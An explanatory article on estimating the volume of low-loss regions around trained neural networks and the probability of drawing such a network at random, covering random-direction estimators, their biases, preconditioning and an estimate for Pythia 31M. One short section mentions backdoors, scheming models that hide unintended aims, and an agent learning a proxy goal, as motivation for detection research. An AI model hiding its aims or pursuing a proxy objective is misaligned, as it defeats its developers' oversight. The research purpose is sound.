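# Measuring the volume of low-loss regions around trained neural networks, and the probability of drawing such a network at random

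## Low-loss regions and why their size might matter

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. Choosing a value for every weight determines the network, so a design with n weights has one possible network for each point in an n-dimensional space, called parameter space. A small image classifier may have a few hundred thousand weights, while large language models have many billions. The point where training stops is surrounded by a region of other weight settings that do the same task almost as well. Researchers try to measure the size of that region, or the probability that randomly drawn weights would fall in it. They suspect that this measurement helps explain why trained networks work well on data they weren't trained on, and which of many possible solutions training will produce.

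### Loss, training and generalization

The loss measures how badly a network does on its training data. A standard loss for classifiers, given in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2019), is the average of −log p over the training examples, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. The value of −log p is 0 when the network is certain of the correct answer, 0.69 when it gives that answer a probability of 50%, and 4.6 when it gives it 1%. Since the loss depends on the weights, it can be treated as a height at each point in parameter space, so people speak of a loss landscape with minima at its low points.

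Training begins by drawing all the weights at random from an initialization distribution, usually Gaussian (a bell curve) or uniform. Gradient descent then repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction in which the loss falls most steeply. The common variant, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates this direction from a small batch of examples at each step.

This procedure uses only the training set, but its purpose is generalization, which means good performance on examples outside that set. Modern networks are often overparameterized, meaning they have more weights than training examples. Such a network can fit almost any labels, even random ones, so it could memorize the training set without generalizing. Huang and colleagues trained a neural network with 269,722 weights and a linear model with 298,369 on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small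 photographs in ten classes. Both reached perfect accuracy on the training images, but on new images the linear model got 49% right and the neural network 92%.

The network's parameter space does contain bad solutions. The same team found one by adding a term to the loss that rewards wrong answers on a separate set of examples. On photographs of house numbers, the resulting network classified every training image correctly but only 28.2% of the test images, while ordinary training of the same design gave 97.1%. Something other than the training score steers ordinary training away from such networks. Vardi's survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes the widespread belief that gradient-based optimizers have an implicit bias, a built-in tendency to reach solutions that generalize. The rival explanation is that good solutions may simply take up more room in the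 loss landscape.

### The region below a cutoff

Measuring how much room a solution takes up requires deciding where it ends. Researchers usually choose a cutoff, the largest loss they will tolerate, and take the connected set of weight settings around the trained network whose loss stays below it. This set is the low-loss region, and the trained network is its anchor. Huang and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.1, at which a network typically gives the right answer a probability of about 90%. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) instead set the cutoff relative to the anchor's loss. They define the region as the largest connected set that contains the anchor θ and in which every point θ′ satisfies L(θ′) < L(θ) + ε, where L is the loss and ε the margin.

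Ordinary volume is an awkward measure for this set because it can be infinite. Many networks use rectified units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling all the weights in one layer of such a network and halving those in the next leaves the outputs exactly the same. This rescaling can be repeated indefinitely, so the region is unbounded. Dinh and colleagues prove that, for networks with one hidden layer, its volume is infinite around every minimum with non-zero weights in both layers. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, avoid this problem by weighting each point by the initialization distribution. The size of a region is then the probability that a randomly initialized network falls inside it before training, which is at most one.

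A low-loss region is different from a basin of attraction, which is the set of starting points from which training reaches a given minimum. One can be large while the other is small, but papers do not always distinguish them. Huang and colleagues argue that a random search is more likely to fall into the attraction basin of a good minimum than of a bad one, but they measure the region where the loss is below the cutoff. They say they chose this region because its volume is easy to compute.

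### How width turns into volume

Volume grows with the power of the dimension. Take two regions of the same shape, one of them 10% wider in every direction. In a plane its area is 1.21 times as large, and in ordinary space its volume is 1.33 times as large. In a hundred dimensions the factor is about 13,800. In a million dimensions, a modest size for a neural network, it is

1.1^1,000,000 ≈ 10^41,393,

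a one followed by more than forty-one thousand zeros. Even a difference in width of a tenth of a percent would give a factor of about 10^434. This is why plots of the loss along a line or a plane can mislead. A good minimum may look only a little broader than a bad one in the picture, while the chance of hitting a region at random depends on its volume, as Huang and colleagues stress.

The example assumes that one region is wider in every direction, which is not true of real regions. The volume of a box or an ellipsoid is proportional to the product of the widths along its axes, so greater widths in some directions can offset smaller widths in others. If a region is 10% wider than another along half a million axes and 10% narrower along the other half million, its volume is about 10^2,182 times smaller, although the average width is the same. Researchers therefore compare logarithms of volumes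 and count the differences in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Errors in the widths also multiply, so overestimating all million widths by 10% makes the estimated volume too large by 41,393 orders of magnitude.

### From flat minima to the volume hypothesis

Interest in these regions goes back to *Flat Minima* (Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, 1997), which defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space over which the error hardly changes. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reasoned that weights at a flat minimum can be described with fewer digits than weights at a sharp one, where a small imprecision greatly increases the error. Doubling the tolerable range of a weight shortens its description by one bit. The minimum description length principle is to choose the model that takes the fewest bits to describe, on the grounds that a short description leaves little room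 for memorized noise.

An earlier conference paper, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, turns the reasoning into an algorithm. It fixes a tolerable error, which plays the part of the cutoff, and draws a box around the current weights. The half-width of the box along weight i, written Δw_i, is how far that weight may shift, while all the others shift too, before the error exceeds the limit. Training then minimizes the ordinary error plus a multiple of

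B = −Σ log Δw_i,

which is both the number of bits needed to describe the weights and, up to a constant, minus the logarithm of the box's volume. In one test the networks had to tell from 200 noisy points whether a point's first coordinate was positive. The noise made an error rate of 9.27% unavoidable. Ten conventionally trained networks ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that floor, and ten trained with the new method 0.00 to 0.25 points above it. The problem is tiny, but the result does favour the idea that flat solutions generalize. It leaves open whether ordinary training, which has no such term in its loss, finds flat solutions anyway.

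Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, proposed volume as the answer to that question. They conjectured that the basins of attraction of good minima fill nearly all of parameter space, so that a random starting point almost surely lies in one. In support, they trained networks from four initialization distributions, six runs each, and every combination led to a good solution, with about 99% test accuracy on handwritten digits and between 79% and 85% on CIFAR-10. They also compared SGD with gradient descent on the full training set and found a gap of at most about 1.5 points, far smaller than the difference between good and terrible minima. This is decent evidence that the noise in SGD is not the main cause. It is weaker evidence for volume as an explanation, because a basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the optimizer reaches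 a given minimum, so its size already depends on the optimizer.

The low-loss region can be defined without mentioning an optimizer. Huang and colleagues shifted the argument about generalization to this region in 2019. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues replaced the optimizer with random sampling, drawing weights until a network fitted the training data. They also named the volume hypothesis, which holds that networks generalize mainly because well-generalizing solutions fill most of the low-loss part of parameter space.

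*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) separates the volume hypothesis from the older flat-minima hypothesis. The flat-minima hypothesis is that a network should do better on new data if its weights can be disturbed without raising the training loss much. The volume hypothesis is that training is biased towards minima with large volumes. Together, the two would explain why training finds networks that generalize. But either could be true without the other, since training could favour large regions that generalize badly, or large regions could generalize well without their size affecting where training ends up.

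### One name for two quantities

Papers on the volume hypothesis measure different things. Some, including those by Scherlis and Belrose and by Fan and colleagues, measure local volume, the space around a single trained network. Others consider all the weight settings that fit the training data, wherever they lie, and measure how much of the total volume belongs to those with 70% test accuracy, how much to those with 90%, and so on. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, measure this second kind of volume and point out that it differs from the local volume in the other two papers.

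The two can disagree because good solutions may be scattered over many separate regions. The total volume of a class of solutions is the number of its regions times their average volume, or in logarithms

log V_total = log N + log V_average.

Suppose one region of bad solutions is 10^1,000 times larger than any single region of good ones. The good solutions still take up more space if there are more than 10^1,000 good regions. Counts can be this large because they grow with dimension much as volumes do. Ten thousand independent binary choices, for example, allow about 10^3,010 combinations. Fan and colleagues make the same point about their own measurements. Volume could therefore still explain why training finds a network in a smaller region than some rival's, if there are very many regions of that kind.

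Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, show one way such numbers can arise. If a small network of width w and depth d explains the data, it can be built into a larger network of width W and depth D in exponentially many ways, and the weights of each copy can change slightly without spoiling it. They prove that a network drawn uniformly from all those that fit the training data will then, with high probability, have an error rate of at most about wdWD divided by the number of training examples, up to logarithmic factors. The large network has on the order of W²D weights, so when wd is much smaller than W, the bound requires far less data than a count of the weights would suggest. The theorem concerns total volume under random drawing and does not cover the size of the region around a particular network or the behavior of gradient descent.

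A large local volume around one good network therefore does not establish that good networks dominate the space, and a small one does not refute it. Pakman and colleagues also object to using either local or total volume as a basic explanation of generalization. They consider such an explanation circular or ill-defined, because whether a solution "generalizes well" depends on the test data as well as the training set. They prefer to start from simplicity bias, the idea that many different weight settings compute the same function and that simple functions have vastly more settings than complicated ones. Good solutions then have large volumes whenever the function to be learned is simple. On this view, volume is still worth measuring, but as an effect of simplicity bias.

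### Volume and learned objectives

The size of these regions also interests people who study which objective an AI system learns. Suppose developers train an agent in mazes where the exit is always in the top right corner. The agent would earn the same training score whether it pursued the exit or the corner, and its behavior would differ only in mazes with the exit elsewhere. If training lands in regions roughly in proportion to their volume, the objective whose networks occupy more volume is more likely to result, and someone who could estimate those volumes might predict it in advance. Scherlis and Belrose similarly hope their estimators might one day help detect backdoors or scheming, in which a model hides aims its developers did not intend. Predicting the objective requires the total volume of all networks that pursue it, since very different networks could pursue the same objective.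 It also requires the assumption about training to be true, which volume measurements alone cannot establish.

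## Estimating volume from distances in random directions

Huang and colleagues estimate a network's local volume by measuring how far the low-loss region extends from it in randomly chosen directions. The method is simple and takes fairly little compute because it needs only the loss at chosen weight settings. Fan and colleagues still used a version of it in 2025. In practice its estimates are much too small, by millions of orders of magnitude according to Scherlis and Belrose. Most of the reasons can be seen in examples small enough to work out by hand.

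### The procedure

Write θ for the anchor and n for the number of weights. The measurement has four steps.

1. Draw n independent numbers from a Gaussian distribution and divide each by the length of the vector they form. This gives a vector u of length 1, with every direction equally likely.
2. Compute the training loss at θ + r·u for various distances r, and find the distance at which it first reaches the cutoff. This distance is the radius r(u).
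3. Repeat these two steps for k directions. Huang and colleagues used 3,000.
4. Raise each radius to the power n, average the results and multiply by ω_n.

In symbols,

V ≈ ω_n · (1/k) Σ r(u_i)^n, with ω_n = π^(n/2) / Γ(1 + n/2).

Here ω_n is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. In the plane ω_n is π, and in ordinary space it is 4π/3. Two networks with the same number of weights have the same ω_n, so it cancels when researchers compare their volumes.

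The second step takes most of the computation. Scherlis and Belrose find each radius by binary search, which starts with an interval containing the edge and repeatedly halves it. Twenty halvings shrink the interval to about a millionth of its original length. Fan and colleagues needed to run the network on the whole dataset 50,000 times for 500 directions, or about 100 times per direction.

The search has to be precise because errors in width multiply across the dimensions. Fan and colleagues suspect that some of their networks had identical volume estimates because the search was too coarse.

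A binary search can also overestimate the radius if the loss rises above the cutoff and falls again between two of the distances it tries. EleutherAI, Scherlis and Belrose's research group, rules this out in a description of the method by requiring the loss to stay below the cutoff at every distance shorter than the radius.

### Why the average gives a volume

Imagine cutting the region into very thin cones that all have their tips at the anchor. A cone that covers a small share p of all directions would have volume p·ω_n if it stopped at distance 1. Stretching it to distance r multiplies each of its n dimensions by r, so its volume becomes p·ω_n·r^n. Adding up the cones gives

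V = ω_n · E[r^n],

where E stands for the average over all directions. The same result follows from integrating in polar coordinates. A shell at distance ρ has an area proportional to ρ^(n−1), and integrating this from 0 to r(u) gives r(u)^n/n. The surface area of the unit sphere is n·ω_n, so the factors of n cancel.

An ellipse with half-axes 1 and 3 makes a good test, since its area is known to be π·1·3 = 3π. At an angle φ from the short axis, the distance r from the centre to the edge satisfies

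1/r² = cos²φ + sin²φ/9.

The average of r² over all angles is exactly 3, and multiplying by ω_2 = π gives the correct area, 3π. The distances have to be squared before they are averaged, because averaging first and then squaring would give only 2.59π.

Even for this ellipse, estimates have a slight tendency to be too low. All directions within 60 degrees of the short axis, two thirds of the total, have r² below the average of 3, and the median r² is 1.8. An estimate from a single random direction would therefore be too low two times out of three. In two dimensions, a few dozen more measurements would correct this.

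### The star-domain restriction

The derivation counts each ray from the anchor only up to where it first crosses the cutoff, and ignores any part of the region that the ray re-enters further out. The formula therefore gives the volume of a star domain, the set of points that a straight line from the anchor can reach without leaving the region. Huang and colleagues confine their region to a neighbourhood of the minimum but don't define that neighbourhood. Scherlis and Belrose supply a definition by showing that the method measures the star domain.

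How much this leaves out depends on how curved the region is. Fan and colleagues give an example with two weights, in which the network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, so only the product w₁w₂ affects the output. Suppose the anchor is at w₁ = w₂ = 1 and the cutoff allows any product between 0.8 and 1.2. The low-loss region is then a curved strip between two hyperbolas. It gets narrower but never ends, and its total area is infinite. Only part of the strip can be reached from the anchor by a straight line that stays inside it, because lines to points farther along cross the upper boundary. The reachable part extends from w₁ = 0.30 to w₁ = 2.67, and their formula gives it an area of about 0.68.

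Many networks have curved valleys of this sort because their layers can be rescaled. Fan and colleagues accept the restriction and see some merit in it. The test loss can vary a great deal across the full region, so a local measure may be more informative about the network at the anchor.

Physicists have met the same difficulty with basins of attraction, which differ from low-loss regions but pose a similar geometric problem for measurement. Zhang and Strogatz, in *Basins with tentacles* (2021), studied rings of coupled oscillators that can settle into many different stable patterns. They found that most of a basin lies in long arms that wind through the space of possible states, beyond the boundary found by slightly disturbing the stable state. Groisman (2026), in *The tentacles landscape*, proves this for a closely related model. As the number of oscillators grows, the fraction of the basin's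 volume in the compact part around the stable state approaches zero. Almost every straight line from that state leaves the basin and re-enters it infinitely many times.

According to Groisman, this restriction had already led Delabays, Tyloo and Jacquod to a wrong result. They sampled near each stable state and concluded that basin size falls off exponentially with the winding number, the number of full turns the phases make around the ring. The true decline is Gaussian, with the square of the winding number in the exponent. The error shows that a local measurement can get the relative sizes of regions wrong as well as their absolute sizes. It doesn't show that low-loss regions have arms like those of these basins. The oscillators' phases wrap around after a full turn, so a ray keeps passing through the same finite space, whereas a network's weights can grow without limit.

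### A region in a thousand dimensions

The estimate is far too small even when the region is an ellipsoid centred on the anchor. Straight lines from the anchor reach every point of such a region, so the star-domain restriction leaves out none of its volume.

Let the ellipsoid have 1,000 dimensions, with 500 half-axes of length 1 and 500 of length 3. Its volume is ω_n·3^500. Since r^1,000 is the same as (r²)^500, an estimate is correct if the average of (r²)^500 equals 3^500. For a direction u with components u_i, the radius satisfies

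1/r² = Σ u_i²/R_i²,

where R_i is the half-axis along dimension i. The squares u_i² add up to 1, so each is 1/1,000 on average. With so many terms the random differences largely cancel, and nearly every direction gives a value close to

1/r² ≈ (1/1,000) · (500·1 + 500·1/9) = 5/9,

or r² ≈ 1.8. The true volume requires 3. The typical single-direction estimate is therefore too small by a factor of (3/1.8)^500, which is about 10^111.

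The typical radius depends on the harmonic mean of the squared half-axes, which is the reciprocal of their average reciprocal. The volume depends on the product of the half-axes, and hence on the geometric mean of their squares. The harmonic mean is never larger than the geometric mean, and the two are equal only when all the half-axes are equal. Scherlis and Belrose derive this for ellipsoids whose half-axes vary smoothly over several orders of magnitude. They add that in real networks a few axes are extreme outliers, which makes the problem worse.

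The harmonic mean depends mostly on the short axes, along which the loss rises steeply. A random direction has some component along every axis, so it leaves the region once the short axes have raised the loss to the limit. If the 500 long half-axes grew from 3 to 100, the true volume would increase by 761 orders of magnitude, but the typical r² would rise only from 1.8 to 2.0.

An introductory forum post, *Hessian and Basin volume*, makes a related criticism in terms of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The Hessian's eigenvalues are the curvatures along the region's principal axes. If the loss is quadratic and may rise by ε, the half-axis along a direction with curvature λ is √(2ε/λ). The volume depends on the product of the curvatures, which is the Hessian's determinant. The harmonic mean of the squared half-axes is 2ε divided by the average curvature, so it depends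 on the sum of the curvatures, which is the Hessian's trace. The post says that the random-direction method is unbiased for finite ellipsoids, but that in practice it has too few samples and tracks something close to the trace. It also describes the opposite problem in regions that are infinite in some directions, where the method has no finite quantity to estimate and the median estimate keeps growing with more samples.

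### Why more samples hardly help

The formula V = ω_n·E[r^n] is exact, so the missing 111 orders of magnitude must come from directions with enormous values of r^n, where most of the ellipsoid's volume lies. A random point inside this ellipsoid typically has a squared distance from the centre of about 5, the ordinary average of 1 and 9. For the ellipsoid to extend that far in a given direction, about 90% of the direction's squared length must lie along the long axes. For a random direction, this share averages 50%, with a standard deviation of only 2.2 percentage points.

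The chance of drawing such a direction is about 1 in 10^111. A general theorem gives the same figure. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) show in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that drawing samples from one probability distribution to estimate an average under another takes about e^D samples, where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the second distribution departs from the first. Here the first distribution is uniform over directions and the second weights each direction by the volume it contains. D is then about 500·ln(5/3) = 255, and e^255 is about 10^111.

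The following table gives the typical result for smaller numbers of directions, again for the ellipsoid with half-axes 1 and 3.

| Directions | Typical shortfall, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| 1 | 111 |
| 50 | 95 |
| 500 | 89 |
| 3,000 | 85 |
| 1,000,000 | 76 |

Huang and colleagues used 3,000 directions. With that many, the largest r² is usually about 2.06, and its 500th power is 29 orders of magnitude above the typical value. Dividing by 3,000 to get the average removes 3.5 of those orders, so the estimate recovers only about a quarter of the shortfall.

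In this calculation one direction supplies nearly the whole sum. Scherlis and Belrose explain why this happens in general. For fixed radii r₁ to r_k,

(1/n) · log Σ r_i^n → log r_max

as n grows, because the high power makes the largest term outweigh all the others together. In their experiments this was already very nearly true for a network with 4,810 weights. Fan and colleagues accordingly approximate log V by n·log r_max, leaving out the constant. They also found that 50 directions gave smaller volumes than 500, as one would expect of a result that depends on the largest radius found so far.

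The volume estimate is unbiased, but its logarithm is biased low. If an estimate is equally likely to be 1 or 10,000, its average is about 5,000, whose base-10 logarithm is 3.7. The average of the two logarithms, 0 and 4, is only 2. By Jensen's inequality, the average logarithm can never exceed the logarithm of the average. The random-direction estimate is correct on average because extremely rare runs would overestimate the volume by a vast amount. Those runs are too rare to see in practice, and all the others give estimates that are too low.

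Measurements on a physical system show the same failure as the toy ellipsoids. Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues (2016), in *Structural analysis of high-dimensional basins of attraction*, studied packings of 32 soft spheres, whose basins have only about 93 dimensions, very few by the standards of neural networks. They measured how much of each basin's volume lies at each distance from the minimum, and what fraction of all the points at that distance belong to the basin. For disordered packings, this fraction was around 10^−30 at the distances that contribute most to the volume. A method that picks random points at each of those distances would never land inside the basin.

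### How widely single directions vary

Scherlis and Belrose also calculate how much the log-volume estimate varies from one direction to the next. Their formula contains an error that affects how the problem grows with the size of the network. For an ellipsoid, write λ_i for 1/R_i² and X for the sum Σ λ_i·u_i², which equals 1/r². They give its variance over random directions as

Var(X) = 2/(n+2) · Var(λ),

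where Var(λ) is the variance of the λ_i. The logarithm of r^n is −(n/2)·log X. The standard approximation for small fluctuations is that the variance of log X is Var(X) divided by the square of the average of X. Multiplying by (n/2)² gives

Var(log r^n) ≈ n²/(2(n+2)) · Var(λ)/E[λ]².

Equation 15 of their paper has n³ where the formula here has n², but the 1,000-dimensional ellipsoid confirms n². Its λ_i are 1 and 1/9, so Var(λ)/E[λ]² is 0.64. With n², the variance is 319 and the standard deviation is 17.9 in natural logarithms, or 7.8 orders of magnitude. This agrees with a direct calculation from the share of a random direction that falls along the long axes. With n³, the standard deviation would be 245 orders of magnitude, more than twice the entire shortfall, and estimates from a few dozen directions would often exceed the true volume.

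With the correction, the standard deviation grows with the square root of n if the spread of the λ_i relative to their average stays the same. Scherlis and Belrose say that the standard deviation is of order n, both in theory and in their experiments. The experimental observation may well be right, because Var(λ)/E[λ]² can itself be almost as large as n if a few curvatures are far larger than the rest. However, the small-fluctuation approximation is no longer reliable in that case.

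Extra sampling helps less under the corrected formula than under the printed one. The shortfall comes from the gap between the harmonic and geometric means, so it is proportional to the dimension n. If the ellipsoid had a million dimensions, again with half the axes 1 and half 3, the shortfall would be about 110,900 orders of magnitude and the standard deviation only 246. Three thousand directions would then recover less than 1% of the shortfall, compared with about a quarter in a thousand dimensions.

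Scherlis and Belrose also give σ²/2 as the size of the Jensen bias when the log-estimate follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With σ = 17.9, the bias would be 160 in natural logarithms, or 69 orders of magnitude, but the true figure is 111 orders of magnitude. The bell curve fits the directions that anyone will sample well, but it understates how far the region extends in the rarest directions. The observed scatter therefore can't be used to estimate reliably how much volume is missing.

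### A safe lower bound

If the estimate is far off, it is probably too low. The estimate is never negative and its average equals the true volume, so frequent large overestimates would push the average too high. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the estimate is at least c times the true volume is at most 1/c. The probability of an overestimate by ten or more orders of magnitude is therefore at most one in ten billion.

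The bound holds for any shape of star domain and any number of directions, even one. It requires that the directions are sampled uniformly and that the search doesn't overstate the radius, for instance by jumping over a ridge. Since the star domain is part of the low-loss region, the estimate is also a lower bound on the whole region's volume. Scherlis and Belrose use this to judge improvements to the method, such as sampling flat directions more often with a correction that keeps the average right. Among unbiased variants, the one that gives the largest estimate is almost certainly closest to the true volume.

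Most research on the volume hypothesis depends on knowing which of two regions is larger, though, and two lower bounds cannot show that. For example, the 1,000-dimensional ellipsoid is larger than a ball of radius 1.5 by 62 orders of magnitude. The method gets the ball's volume exactly right, because the radius is the same in every direction. With 3,000 directions, it underestimates the ellipsoid's volume by 85 orders of magnitude, so the ball appears to be larger by 23 orders of magnitude.

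Fan and colleagues defend using the method to compare regions. They argue that numerical errors don't matter if the differences between regions are larger, as they appear to be for the networks they studied. They also found the same trends with 50 directions as with 500. The first point is sound if the errors are known to be smaller than the differences, but the scatter of the samples can't show that. The agreement between 50 and 500 directions is weaker evidence than it looks, because both samples are far too small to include the directions that account for most of the volume. In the example of the ball and the ellipsoid, 50, 500 and a million directions all rank the two volumes in the wrong order.

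They also directly compared the radii for networks trained on small and large sets of handwritten digits. Most measures, including the smallest, average and largest radius, ranked the regions in the same order. This is good evidence that one region extends further in typical directions. Showing that it also has the larger volume would require an upper bound on the other region's volume, which distances in random directions do not provide.

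## The probability of drawing a trained language model at random

In 2025 Scherlis and Belrose revised the random-direction method so that it underestimates volume less and can handle infinite regions. Their version still draws random directions and searches for the region's edge, but it samples flat directions more often and measures the region as a probability under the initialization distribution. It also defines the region by the network's outputs rather than by its loss. With this method they estimated that the chance of drawing Pythia 31M, a small language model, at random is about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

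### A region of similar behavior

The edge of the region depends on the KL divergence between the outputs of the anchor and those of the altered network. If the anchor gives the possible answers to some input the probabilities p_i, and the altered network gives them q_i, the divergence is

D = Σ p_i · ln(p_i / q_i).

The KL divergence between the predictions of the anchor (the trained network) and those of another network is zero when they agree and grows as they differ. Scherlis and Belrose average it over a set of held-out inputs and usually set the cutoff at 0.01 nats. This is a strict limit. If the anchor gives two answers 50% each, a network that gives them 57% and 43% is already at the cutoff.

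The KL measure needs only inputs, not correct answers. It is zero, its lowest possible value, at the anchor however far training has progressed, so it also works for half-trained networks that are far from a minimum of the loss. But a KL region contains networks that behave like the anchor, while the volume hypothesis concerns all networks that fit the training data. Two networks can have the same loss and make different mistakes, and a network that improves on the anchor falls outside the KL region once its answers differ enough.

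### Sampling flat directions more often

Uniformly random directions almost never point along the long axes of a region, where most of its volume lies. The remedy is importance sampling, which means drawing the useful cases more often and correcting for it afterwards. Each uniformly random direction u is multiplied by a matrix P, the preconditioner, to give v = Pu. The search then finds the radius r along v̂, the vector of length 1 that points the same way as v. The estimate becomes

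V ≈ ω_n · (1/k) Σ r(v̂_i)^n / |v_i|^n.

The matrix P stretches space along some directions and squeezes it along others, and its determinant must be 1 so that volumes stay the same. Applying its inverse to the region gives a new region of equal volume, whose radius along u is r(v̂)/|v|. The formula is therefore the old one applied to the new region. It is unbiased for every such P, and the choice of P only affects how far a typical estimate falls below the true volume.

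The ellipse with half-axes 1 and 3 shows what a perfect choice does. Let P multiply the first coordinate by 1/√3 and the second by √3, which gives a determinant of 1. At an angle φ,

|v|² = cos²φ/3 + 3·sin²φ, and r² = 3·|v|².

The preconditioner turns the ellipse into a circle, so the ratio r²/|v|² is 3 at every angle. Each direction therefore gives the exact area of 3π, and the variance is zero. With the same two factors, one direction also gives the exact volume of the 1,000-dimensional ellipsoid with half-axes 1 and 3. The estimate from 3,000 directions without a preconditioner is 85 orders of magnitude too small.

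For a quadratic cost with Hessian H, the half-axes are proportional to one over the square root of the curvature, so the perfect choice is proportional to H^(−1/2). Real Hessians have curvatures close to zero, which would make some entries explode, and Scherlis and Belrose add a small constant ε to the denominator. Size is a bigger obstacle. The Hessian of a network with 31 million weights has about 10^15 entries. A cheaper preconditioner uses only the diagonal, which holds one curvature per weight:

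P_ii ∝ 1 / (√|H_ii| + ε).

HesScale approximates this diagonal efficiently. For the largest networks, the substitute is a running average of each weight's squared gradient (the "second moment"), which requires no extra computation because the Adam optimizer already keeps it to set its step sizes.

### The full Hessian does badly

Scherlis and Belrose compared these options on a network of 4,810 weights trained on small images of handwritten digits, using 3,000 directions for each preconditioner.

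| Preconditioner | Best ε | Estimated volume |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Smallest, with the full Hessian |
| Full Hessian | 0.1 | About the same as with none |
| Adam's average gradient | 0.001 | In between |
| Hessian diagonal | 0.01 | Much larger |
| HesScale | 0.01 | Much larger |
| Adam's average squared gradient | 0.001 | Much larger |

The researchers tuned ε separately for each one by keeping the value that gave the largest estimate. This is safe because large overestimates are very improbable, and trying ten values makes a large overestimate at most ten times as likely.

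It is odd that the full Hessian helps so little, since it contains all the information in the diagonal and more. Scherlis and Belrose suspect a kind of overfitting. The Hessian describes the curvature right at the anchor, and the flattest directions there may not line up exactly with the longest directions of the whole region. Even a small misalignment can greatly shorten the distance to the edge. In an ellipse with half-axes 1 and 1,000, a line from the center one degree off the long axis reaches the edge at a distance of 57 rather than 1,000. This would explain the full Hessian's poor results, but not why stretching only along individual weights helps so much. Scherlis and Belrose leave that question open.

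On Pythia 31M, with 1,000 directions, the squared-gradient preconditioner raised the estimate several standard deviations above most of those made without preconditioning. More sampling could not realistically have raised it that far. Nobody knows how far the estimate still falls below the true value. According to the documentation for EleutherAI's *Tyche* (2024), the software that implements the method, the method is very fast but "can lead to dramatic underestimates", and a slower, more precise replacement is unfinished.

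### Infinite regions and the Gaussian measure

A preconditioner can't help when the true volume is infinite. In the digits data, some pixels are blank in every validation image. A weight attached to such a pixel always multiplies zero, so it can take any value without changing the outputs, and the region extends infinitely in that weight's direction. Each random direction also changes weights that do affect the outputs, so its radius is finite, and the plain method wrongly returns a finite volume.

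Weighting points by the initialization distribution keeps the result finite. Instead of raising the radius to the power n, Scherlis and Belrose integrate the distribution's density ρ, usually a Gaussian centred on zero, along the ray from the anchor θ to the edge:

P(region) ≈ n·ω_n · (1/k) Σ |v_i|^(−n) · ∫₀^r(v̂_i) ρ(θ + t·v̂_i) · t^(n−1) dt.

The factor t^(n−1) again accounts for the widening of each cone with distance. At large distances, the Gaussian density falls faster than this factor grows, so even a ray that never leaves the region contributes a finite amount. For a large network, the integrand has an extremely sharp peak. The calculation approximates it by a bell curve, with an error smaller than the computer's rounding error.

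Suppose two weights are each drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The first must stay within 0.01σ of zero to keep the loss low, and the second has no effect. The low-loss region is then an endless strip with infinite area, but a random draw lands in it only 0.8% of the time. For a strip of the same width centred on 3σ, the chance would be 0.009%. A region's probability therefore depends on its location as well as its size. EleutherAI mentions centring the Gaussian on the anchor instead, as researchers do for a related measure called the learning coefficient. That would remove the effect of location, but the result would no longer be the chance of drawing the network at initialization.

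### The estimate for Pythia 31M

Pythia is a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training, which makes it convenient for this kind of research. Scherlis and Belrose compared outputs on 20 text sequences containing 10,926 tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes. At a cutoff of 0.01 nats, they estimate the probability of drawing Pythia 31M from its initialization distribution as

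1 / 10^(3.6 × 10^8).

They liken this to correctly guessing one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

According to the documentation of *Tyche*, the search for the edge of the region may stop anywhere within 10% of the cutoff. If the cost function is roughly quadratic, this changes the radius by about 5% and the probability by about 640,000 orders of magnitude, which is less than 0.2% of the exponent.

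The figure covers only one region around one network. Reordering a layer's hidden units, along with their weights, gives a network elsewhere in parameter space with identical outputs, so the chance of drawing any network that behaves like Pythia 31M is higher. Reordering alone makes little difference to the exponent, though, because six layers of 1,024 hidden units have about 10^15,800 orderings, which would change 360,000,000 to 359,984,200.

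### Probability as description length

The negative logarithm of a probability can be read as the length of a message in bits. Suppose a sender and a receiver share an endless list of weight settings drawn at random from the initialization distribution. The sender can then send a network that behaves like the anchor by giving the position of the first setting that falls in the region. If the region has probability P, this position is typically around 1/P, and writing it down takes about log₂(1/P) bits. For Pythia 31M, that is 1.2 billion bits, or 150 megabytes.

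The minimum description length principle then adds the cost of sending the training data with the network's help:

total length = −log₂ P(region) + average over the region of Σ −log₂ p(x_i),

where p(x_i) is the probability that a network gives to training example x_i. Scherlis and Belrose justify this with the bits-back argument of Hinton and van Camp from 1993, by which the choice of a particular network within the region is free of charge. They write the formula for networks spread evenly over the region. When the initialization distribution is Gaussian, an even spread makes the message somewhat longer, and in an infinite region it is impossible. Drawing the networks from the initialization distribution, restricted to the region, gives exactly −log₂ P.

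Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) build a similar code in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. Each network's code length is the logarithm of the ratio of the total volume of parameter space to the volume of parameter settings that behave like that network.

All these lengths depend on the distribution that the sender and receiver agree on beforehand. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) calls this choice seemingly arbitrary for codes of the bits-back type. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) reports that such codes also perform poorly in practice, compressing data only with networks that predict less well. Networks compressed data far better under a prequential code, in which the receiver trains the network on the examples sent so far and the sender doesn't have to send any weights. A long description under a bits-back code may therefore be due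 more to the code than to the network.

### Thirty-nine bits per weight

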